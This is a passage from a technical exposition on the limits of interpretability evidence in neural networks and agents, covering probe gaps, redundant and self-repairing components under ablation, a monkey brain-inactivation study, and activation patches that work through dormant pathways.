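Allchin calls it a perception gap when the network could represent the state but the trained agent's activations do not reveal it. One task used the check-digit rule for EAN barcodes, which gives an automaton with 20 states and 10 symbols. The agent fell short of the best possible reward by 0.82, and the probe gap was +0.03, about chance. In an initial capacity test with 10,000 examples, the network failed to fit this automaton, but with 104,000 examples it reached an accuracy of 1.0. Relying on the smaller test would therefore have meant wrongly attributing the failure to the architecture.

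In a planning gap, the probe can read the state but the agent still earns little reward. In one task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gap was +0.62 but the reward was only 0.41 of the best possible. Besides tracking how much of the pattern is in place, the agent must time the pattern to finish on the last step, because one more symbol would break it.

In nine tasks the agent missed at least a quarter of the best possible reward and behaved in nearly the same way, but the probe gap ranged from 0.03 on the barcode task to 0.65 on a task whose sequences had to end in 101. Across all tasks, neither the missing reward nor the further drop on longer sequences was a good predictor of whether the state was readable.

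The barcode result is not a conflict between probe and behavior, since the agent plays badly and the state is missing. A real conflict would be high reward without a readable state. To see how often this occurs, Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata and counted the state as recovered if the probe closed at least half the distance between the majority guess and perfect accuracy. The reported counts give this table:

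| | State recovered | State not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at least 0.85 of the best | 26 | 2 |
| Reward below 0.85 of the best | 21 | 104 |

Only 2 of the 106 perception gaps came with high reward. A more useful comparison is that the state was readable on 26 of the 28 automata where the agents played well, but in only 21 of the 125 cases where they played badly. These rates would differ in another sample, because Allchin deliberately included many automata of a hard-to-learn kind.

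In permutation automata, no symbol sends two different states to the same state, so the effect of an early symbol never disappears. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 had perception gaps, compared with 20 of the other 50 automata. Allchin tentatively suggests that this is because reward carries almost no information about early choices. On parity, a single random symbol later in the sequence makes an even and an odd count equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An early choice then affects the reward only if the agent controls every later step. For ten steps and p = 0.5, the probability of this is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The argument applies to an agent that does not yet react to later symbols, and it does not prove that learning is impossible.

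The perception gaps also persisted under two checks of the probe. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, 103 of the 106 gaps remained. A probe might also seem to fail because it has to recover distinctions that are irrelevant to good play, so Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best choices for every number of steps remaining. No automaton changed category.

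### When the state is readable and play is still poor

A planning gap doesn't show whether the agent uses the state. On the task with sequences ending in 101, Allchin edited the activations along the probe's direction for the state and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one predicted for the new state. The symbol changed as predicted in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random edits of the same size. The edits did clearly better than random ones in three of the five runs and no better in the other two. In seven policies given extra training to predict the state, which serve as a positive control, the same kind of edit worked in 32 to 68 percent of cases. Some of the agents with planning gaps therefore use the state and still play badly, while in others the state may be readable but unused.

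The readable state may also be only retained input. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to look at an object near the start of a maze and later choose the matching side of a junction. Agents with two common recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, stayed at the chance rate of 0.50 in all ten training runs, although a probe could identify the object from their memory with AUROCs of 0.928 and 0.876. The information was therefore available, but it did not come from training, since probing an untrained network gave AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. Adding a reward for exploring raised the success rate by 0.42 for the GRU and 0.48 for the LSTM.

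In another of their environments, where the agent must find and remember an invisible path, the exploration reward raised one architecture's success from 0.17 to 0.62, while the AUROC for the path rose by only 0.016. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the reward changed the agent's behavior but not how well it encoded the path. They probed only two runs of each agent, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

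Language models show the same pattern. In preliminary experiments, Allchin trained Qwen2.5-3B on a task in which the symbols spell a binary number that must be divisible by 7. In one run, reward fell from 0.66 to 0.06 of the best possible, which is worse than random play, while the probe's accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.78. The probe's accuracy had been 0.87 before any training, so the model had not acquired the readable state by learning the task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall was there.

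*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical cases written by physicians. A linear classifier on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1 percent of the hazards. These figures are not directly comparable, because even a model that ranked the cases perfectly would miss most hazards if it flagged only the most extreme ones. A high threshold for flagging may therefore explain part of the gap.

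A researcher can find planning gaps without any access to activations. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tests systems that expose no hidden states by asking them separate questions about the exact situation in which they have to act. Every strong system erred mainly by failing to act on facts it could state. In ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks described in text, one system read the state almost perfectly. Giving it the next sub-goal improved its result by 16 points, a gain that no amount of additional facts produced. Poor play is thus weak evidence that the state is missing, whether the researcher looks for it with a probe or with questions.

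### Codes that a linear probe misses

An agent's skill can also depend on a variable that no linear probe finds, because the network stores that variable nonlinearly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal in grids drawn as text. They trained probes to tell whether a cell held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding, given the cell's coordinates and the model's activations from the end of the prompt. A small neural network was right about 70 percent of the time and a linear probe 39.1 percent, so they conclude that the model encodes a rough map nonlinearly. About 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal, but someone with only the linear probe might have decided that the model had hardly any map.

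The design of the linear probe probably explains part of its failure. The probe treats the coordinates as two more inputs to a weighted sum, so it can only divide each grid into a few regions with straight borders, one for each type of cell. It could not reproduce scattered walls, however the network stored them. A fairer test of a linear code would fit a separate probe for each cell.

Even the nonlinear probe missed some information, since the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5 percent of the time, less often than on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoding lost information by choosing only the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal. They also found that 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which would mean that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than poor use of it. But some wrong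 moves would be right on almost any other map, and without a baseline for how often that happens, it is hard to tell how many errors the decoded map explains.

The information may also be spread over many places. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal had been moved. Patching a single layer did not change the chosen action in any of 456 runs, even when the patch covered every position of the grid, but patching all layers at once did. A probe or patch confined to one place can therefore miss information available elsewhere in the model.

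A probe may also fail because the model encodes a variable only roughly, as the object-counting models in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* suggest. The researchers took the middle-layer activation of a square in an image with two objects and copied it to the same square in an image with no other objects. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although the patch added no object. Such patches moved the count toward that of the source image but did not reliably reproduce it. In one test with three objects, the count rose from 1 to 2 and never reached 3. The activation seems to carry a rough signal about the total, which would explain why a probe for the exact count does badly.

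That probe was also trained on only 750 images, with 768 numbers per activation, so a weak signal would be hard to find. The same amount of data was enough for over 90 percent accuracy in the last layers, which shows that the probe could detect a clear signal but not how much of a weak one it would miss.

### Skills that lie partly outside the network

Some agents do part of their computation outside the network that the researcher probes. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations before each move. The network guides the search, and training adjusts the network to match the moves favored by the search. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied a version that played Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. One basic pattern is the bridge, two pieces separated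 by two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player connects the pieces by filling the other.

Lovering and colleagues trained probes to detect each of nine such concepts in the network's activations. They also built boards to test whether the agent could use each concept. In the bridge test, for example, the agent loses unless it fills the remaining cell. They ran these tests at 21 points during training, both on the full system with search and on the network's own choice of move. The system with search began to pass before the network alone did, and behavior began to improve before probe accuracy did. They think the search discovers the concepts and the network absorbs them later.

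If so, there was a period when AlphaZero could play a bridge before its network had learned to represent one. A failed probe in that period would be misleading about the agent, even though it was correct about the network, because the skill came from the search. But Lovering and colleagues ran no causal test. They did not check whether the network's mistakes in recognizing a pattern led to mistakes in play, so even the later agreement between probes and behavior does not show that the agent used what the probes read.

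Language model agents can store information outside their activations by writing it down. Okcu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's location on the grid became harder to read from its activations after the model had reasoned in text. A probe identified the correct cell 34.8 percent of the time before the reasoning and 13.1 percent after it. Yet the model's actions became more consistent with the decoded state. They estimated how much the model values each position, then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best action given the decoded state. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The estimate is rough, since the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four actions.

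A drop in readability may not hurt the model, because the grid is still in the prompt and the reasoning is still in the text. The text strongly affects the action. When Okcu and colleagues combined one grid with part of the reasoning written for another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the actual grid. Steering the activations of the last few reasoning tokens toward a chosen action worked in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random edit of the same size. Replacing those activations completely worked in 20.8 percent of cases. Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the signal is unused.

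### Looking for a shortcut

A failed probe cannot refute a skill that the agent has demonstrated, since the variable may be in another form or place. But it raises the possibility that the agent succeeds by a shortcut that doesn't need the variable. Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass all of their Hex tests for useful patterns by blocking any chain that is about to win. It would then seem to understand bridges and several other patterns without representing any of them.

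Parity has a partial shortcut too. If the environment has just drawn a random symbol, the agent can repeat it on its next turn. Two equal symbols never change whether the number of 1s is even, so the repeat cancels the random symbol's effect. The agent has to remember only that symbol, not the running count, so a probe for the count could fail even though the agent does better than chance.

Allchin shows how to measure the most that such a shortcut can achieve on an automaton task, by computing the highest reward available to any policy that remembers only the last m symbols. On the divisibility-by-7 task, with eight symbols and the agent in control of 80 percent of the steps, random play earns 0.18 of the best possible reward. Remembering one symbol allows up to 0.71, two symbols 0.76 and four symbols 0.96. An agent that scores 0.90 could therefore be relying on the last four symbols alone,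 so it would not be surprising if a probe failed to find the automaton's state. Reward that stayed above 0.96 would rule this out. If the probe still failed, the more likely explanation would be that it was applied to the wrong part of the network or tested for the wrong kind of code. A single score above 0.96 is not enough, because sampling noise pushed some of Allchin's measured scores above 1.00.

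## Removing a part changes little, though the agent depends on it

An ablation that doesn't change behavior is hard to interpret. Suppose moving the coin to the other side reliably turns an agent around, so its behavior clearly depends on which side the coin is on. A researcher ablates a unit that seems to carry this information, and the agent still walks to the coin. The agent may never have used that unit, but ablating a unit it does use can give the same result. Another unit may carry the same information, which may be enough to produce the behavior. A later part of the network may compensate for the unit's loss. Or a later part may have been counteracting the unit's effect, so the ablation removes both the effect and the counteraction, and the two changes partly cancel.

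### Copies, any of which is enough

Let two units, h1 and h2, each be 1 when the coin is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. The agent steps right when

output = max(h1, h2)

is 1, and left when it is 0. With the coin on the right, the output is max(1, 1) = 1. Setting h1 to 0 gives max(0, 1) = 1, and setting h2 to 0 gives max(1, 0) = 1, so neither ablation changes the step. Setting both to 0 gives 0, and the agent walks away from the coin. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would find two useless units, although the agent relies on nothing else.

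The original coin agent also had two carriers, but it added them, so zeroing one still made a step to the right less likely. When an agent adds copies of a signal, removing one has a measurable effect, though the change in probability can be tiny. Suppose x = 4 × h1 + 4 × h2, with the same formula as before for the probability of a step to the right. The probability is 0.9997 with both units, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing one unit changes the probability by less than 0.02 but halves x, so a researcher who records x can see that each unit contributes.

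*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this problem to a long debate in the philosophy of causation. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C but not without it. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. By Lewis's test, the shattering depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Ablating a single unit applies Lewis's test to a network.

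Lewis later widened the theory so that a cause could influence how or when an effect occurs, not just whether it does. Recording x instead of the chosen action is a similar refinement. It helps when the copies are added together, but not when their maximum is taken, because removing one unit then leaves the output unchanged.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a test that handles the bottle better. They ask whether the effect depends on the cause under some contingency, in which certain other variables are held at chosen values. If Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does Billy's. The definition restricts the choice of contingency, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. In a later version, Halpern allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. The two throws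 together are then the cause, and each is a part of it. For the two units, the researcher has to intervene on both under either version. The earlier one involves holding h2 at 0 and varying h1, while the later one involves changing both at once.

It is hard to know which components to test together. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. That makes 10,296 pairs of heads, before counting larger groups. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set under test. With exact copies, however, removing any one of them has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing which to add first.

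Mueller also suggests activating a unit when it is inactive, as well as ablating it when it is active. With the coin on the left, both units are 0, and setting h1 to 1 makes the agent step right. Testing each unit this way finds both copies without searching over pairs. Researchers still need ablation, because if the agent needed both units, so that the output was min(h1, h2), activating one would do nothing, while ablating one would change the step. Activating one unit alone also creates an unnatural combination of values, as patching one does.

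It is unclear how often trained networks contain exact copies. Mueller cites indirect evidence of redundancy, such as developers' ability to prune networks without losing much performance, and researchers have found redundant channels for the goal's position in a maze-solving agent. But in 2024 Mueller knew of no group of parts in a large language model that had the same effect whether some or all of them were active. Causes in a network usually add up, and when they do, a sensitive measure can detect the effect of each. Mueller argues that missing the exceptions still matters, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so ablating one component at a time could systematically hide those kinds.

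### Direct and total effects

When a researcher ablates a part, every later part receives a different input and may change as well. An ordinary ablation therefore measures the total effect on the output, including the effect of those later changes. The direct effect is the difference the ablation would make to the output if all other parts kept their original values.

In a transformer, the direct effect of removing a part is easy to compute. Each attention layer and each MLP layer (a small feedforward network that processes one position at a time) adds a vector to a running sum. The model uses the final sum to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Apart from a normalization step, each logit is the sum of the parts' contributions, so this effect is the loss of the removed part's contribution.

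The total effect of an ablation can be smaller than the direct effect, even though the ablation can also disrupt later parts. *The Hydra Effect* gives two toy networks in which the total effect is zero. In both, an input u, here 3, sets x = u, and the output is y = x + f. The first network shows what the paper calls erasure. Its f is −x, so y is 3 − 3 = 0. Setting x to 0 makes f equal to 0 as well, and y stays at 0. The second network shows self-repair. Its f is 0 as long as x equals u, and u otherwise, so y is 3 + 0 = 3. Setting x to 0 raises f to 3, and y stays at 3.

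In both networks, removing x has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of 0. But if the input u changes from 3 to 5, the self-repairing network's output rises to 5, while the erasing network's output stays at 0. A part can therefore have a large direct effect without influencing behavior at all, and changing the environment can reveal this when an ablation can't.

Mueller retells an example of Ned Hall's with the same structure. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of the ducking and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one part of a network can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, even though removing the first changes the output very little.

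### Parts that respond to the loss

Researchers first described this kind of compensation in GPT-2 Small in 2022. They studied how the model completes sentences that mention two people and should end with the name of the one who receives something. Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name.

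Philosophers call this situation preemption. For example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's would have shattered a moment later. According to Mueller, ablating one component at a time would find the first cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would keep the output unchanged when the first component is removed. Halpern's later definition of causation handles the bottle example by holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Measuring a component's direct effect is similar, because it holds all other components at their original values. *The Hydra Effect* suggests using Halpern's framework to decide whether the original component or its backup is responsible for an output.

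That paper's experiments used Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers, and 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements per prompt, and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. In the examples they show, replacing the output of one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more to the model's preferred answer. They named the effect after the Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off.

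The compensation was strongest around the middle of the network and somewhat beyond it. At layer 23, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variance in how much the later layers compensated. In the middle layers, the compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so an ablation there would show only about 30 percent of the direct effect. When the backup heads were discovered, the suspected cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so favors networks that can work without them. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect.

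At layer 23, however, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer. Once the attention layer that promoted the answer was removed, these MLP layers lowered the logit less, rather than promoting the answer themselves.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this in several model families, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models, and focused on the 2 percent of tokens where each head contributed most.

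Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than replaced the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with sizable direct effects, the direct effect was not clearly related to the result of ablating them.

Part of the repair came from normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running sum by a number S that reflects the sum's size. Ablating a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, with nothing but normalization after it,

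change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they call this figure a rough indication.

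Other repair came from individual neurons. Suppose an early part adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early part also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But which neurons mattered most varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of tokens.

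Rushing and Nanda speculate about another explanation for backups that actually take over. An early part might signal that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do it might signal that it is done. If that head were missing, the second signal wouldn't be sent, so a later head would do the task. They report some support for this idea: the backup name movers began to copy names when they received the input that the name movers normally get. But they also note that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups. They conclude that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation."

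### Parts that already opposed the signal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single explanation. In their view, the parts that seem to repair the damage were already responding to the removed signal in the intact network, and they keep responding by the same rule after the ablation.

Four language models from different families judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The outcome was the margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each model, the verdict depended heavily on one or two neurons, called the core. Giving the core the values it had on the partner statement removed 52.7 to 56.6 percent of the margin.

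Instead of only removing the core's signal, they varied its strength. If the core has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and a dose λ sets the core to

m + λ × (a − a′)/2.

At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes true from false. All the usual ablations are points on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose which point. Suppose a neuron is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The formula becomes 4 + 2λ, so setting the neuron to zero means λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it. Replacing activations with their average comes closer to λ = 0, but not on every prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues did this to two name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, λ fell outside the natural range of −1 to 1 for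 40 percent of prompt pairs with one head and 8 percent with the other. This variation in λ could explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

To measure a later part's contribution E, they held the core at a chosen dose and replaced the later part's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The resulting loss of margin is E. It is positive if the part supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

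E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here *own* is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the core. We call the part a relay if γ is positive, because its support for the verdict rises and falls with the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, because its contribution rises as that signal weakens. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, the line for true statements is about −0.40 − 0.40λ, which predicts contributions of −0.80 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = −1. The measured values were −0.77 and +0.02.

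In an invented example of how a counterweight distorts an ablation, the core contributes 5λ to the margin, one later part has own = 1 and γ = −2, and the two contributions add.

| Dose λ | Core | Later part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the signal lowers the margin by only 3, although the core's direct effect is 5. The later part offsets the other 2 by following the rule 1 − 2λ, as it has throughout, though the offset looks like repair. The drop of 3 correctly measures how much the output changes if the core's signal disappears, but not how much the core itself contributes.

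A backup that switches on only after the core's signal is nearly gone could produce the same margins with the signal intact and with it removed. Let the core again contribute 5λ, let everything else contribute −1, and let a backup add 2 once λ falls below 0.25. The margin is 4 in the intact network and 1 with the signal removed, as before. At λ = 0.5, however, it is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, compared with 2.5 in the earlier network. Halving the signal therefore distinguishes the two networks, which removing it entirely can't do.

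Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, each a fixed vector that a neuron or an attention head adds to the running sum in varying amounts. Slopes were reliably different from zero for 68 directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 does not measure how common counterweights are in general. Parts whose weights were better aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model.

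They fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance there, depending on the model, which counts against a response that stays flat and then suddenly rises. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so many smooth curves would have passed this test. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error at the new doses, after allowing for measurement noise. The curvature was small, so the straight line is still a useful approximation in this range. At stronger doses, beyond λ = −1, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines.

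The name "counterweight" can also mislead, because it refers only to the slope. One direction in Mistral-7B has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so its contribution is about 0.002 in the intact model (λ = 1) and rises to 0.095 when the core's signal is gone. It opposed nothing beforehand and behaves like a backup that takes over gradually. The law covers both parts that reduce their opposition and parts that increase their support, and telling them apart requires the value at λ = 1.

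The claim of a single explanation is also broader than the evidence supports, since the main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they had swapped the core's signal for its opposite instead of deleting it. They accept that deletion shrinks the running sum and that normalization matters in that case. In another test, on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the name movers could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The head with by far the steepest slope, −0.89, was one that earlier research had found to suppress the token the model is about to predict. An eighth head's response was curved, but it became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled that suppressing head. Counterweights therefore explain much of the original case of self-repair,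 but not every case.

### A brain area with a null result

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain. In a common experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction by looking at one of two targets. As it watches, the firing rates of many LIP neurons rise or fall at a speed that depends on the strength of the motion, as if the neurons were adding up the evidence.

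Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion. They first measured how well the neurons' activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.70 for LIP and 0.54 for MT. They then injected a drug that silences neurons and confirmed with electrodes that it had worked. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 percent. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced it by 3.7 percent, which was not statistically significant, and did not bias the monkeys' choices.

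This null result had unusually good support. The large effect of silencing MT showed that the task could reveal a deficit. In a separate task, where the monkeys could freely choose either target, silencing LIP made them choose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere 8.9 percent less often, so the drug was strong enough to change behavior. Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation, but performance didn't change within or across sessions, and placing both targets on the affected side produced no clear deficit. Even so, they noted that other brain areas might do the same work in parallel and make LIP unnecessary in this task.

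Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and examined the first trials after the injection separately. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. Across the sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were at first right on about 60 percent of trials when the correct target was on the affected side and 80 to 100 percent when it was on the other side.

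The bias usually faded within a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the same kind of drug as in the earlier study, it also weakened from session to session. The fourth received a different treatment, and its bias grew with the dose. The compensation was specific to the trained task, since two of the monkeys still avoided the affected side when they chose between treats on either side in a simple test at the end of the experiment.

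An average over a whole session can hide such an effect. If a bias of 20 percentage points shrinks steadily to zero over the first 500 of 2,000 trials, the session average is only 2.5 points. But averaging doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Katz and colleagues checked for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections reached only some of the relevant neurons, so the effects were weaker and other neurons could compensate faster. They also point out that the moving patterns were different and may have given the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time.

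In their experiments, silencing LIP mainly biased the monkeys' choices toward one side and had an inconsistent effect on sensitivity, so the results don't show that LIP adds up the evidence. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, a later study of a connected brain region, still describes the LIP experiments as finding either a choice bias or no effect. But the null result from 2016 could mean either that LIP plays no part in such decisions or that the rest of the brain makes up for its loss. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a negative result from silencing a region does not rule out a causal role for it.

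### Telling the cases apart

A network with fixed weights can't learn to work without a part, as the monkeys apparently did, but it can still compensate. Later layers can respond within a single decision, and a recurrent network can rebuild information in its memory over several steps, as the Sokoban network seemed to do once the edits stopped. An agent can also recover by observing the world again. If a corrupted memory makes it step the wrong way once while the coin is still in view, it can turn around and collect the coin, so its success rate barely changes. A researcher should therefore record the first action after an ablation as well as the result of the episode.

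Other tests compare the part under study, A, with another part, B, that might explain the small effect. The table shows idealized results.

| Relation between A and B | Direct effect of A | Remove B alone | Remove both | Weaken A by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior uses B but not A | None | Large loss | Same loss as removing B | No change |
| A and B are copies, and the output takes the larger | None | No change | Large loss | No change |
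| B takes over once A is nearly gone | Large | No change | Large loss | Loss, because B has not yet taken over |
| B opposes A in proportion to its signal | Large | Gain | Same loss as removing A | Half the loss from removing A |

A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation or opposition. But a part with no direct effect can still matter. In the example with max(h1, h2), removing h1 while holding h2 at 1 leaves the output at 1, so copies of this kind have no direct effect either, and only removing both shows that the agent depends on them.

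*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how much joint removal can help when researchers already know one of the parts. It returns to the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified three main name movers and eight backups. Ranking the other heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model barely separated the backups from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were ablated raised the AUROC to 0.94. This approach can't be used when nobody knows which part to remove first, as with exact copies.

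Like any other edit, joint removal needs a random control of the same size. The joint effect should also exceed the sum of the separate effects, but whether it does can depend on the scale. In the earlier example with x = 4 × h1 + 4 × h2, removing either unit lowers x by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so the effects simply add. The same removals look like strong redundancy on the probability scale, where removing either unit alone lowers the probability by less than 0.02 and removing both lowers it by 0.50.

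A single ablation without an effect doesn't refute clear evidence from the environment. If moving only the coin reliably turns the agent around, the agent responds to the coin's position. But this doesn't show that the removed unit carries the position. That claim becomes doubtful if a working ablation has no effect, the unit has no direct effect, removing it together with the likely alternatives makes no difference, and activating it does nothing. *The Hydra Effect* warns that important parts may be more likely than others to withstand ablation, so ranking parts by the effect of removing each one can put some of the most important near the bottom.

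## Edits that change behavior by a route the agent does not use

A successful edit can mislead as badly as a failed one, because it may work through a dormant pathway, which can produce the behavior but never does on natural inputs. For example, if changing some activations makes the agent turn around as predicted, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the agent normally uses those activations to choose its direction. The risk is greatest when a computer searches for the edit, because a search that rewards any change in the output does not favor the pathway the network normally uses. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where such searches are common.

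### A patch that wakes a dormant unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three units. Its input is a single number x, which in an agent could be the distance to the coin. Units 1 and 3 copy x, unit 2 stays at 0, and the output is

y = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3,

so y always equals x. Unit 1 carries the input but is disconnected, because no value of unit 1 changes the output. Unit 2 is dormant. It is 0 on every input, but it would change the output if something moved it. Only unit 3 passes the input on.

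Suppose x = 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in values from a run with x = 5, where the units are (5, 0, 5).

| What the researcher patches | Units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction along the sum of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

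The last row needs a different kind of patch. Instead of replacing whole units, it replaces the part of the activations that lies along one direction v, a vector of length 1, and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was:

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v.

Here h holds the activations of the current run and h′ those of the other run. For the sum of units 1 and 2, v is (0.707, 0.707, 0). Then v · h is 0.707 and v · h′ is 3.536. Multiplying their difference, 2.828, by v gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to h, which is (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

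The difference between the two runs comes entirely from unit 1, which has no effect on the output. The patch moves half of that difference into unit 2, which does affect the output. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the sum of units 1 and 2 carries the input through the network. A simple check is to patch both units in full, which leaves the output unchanged.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

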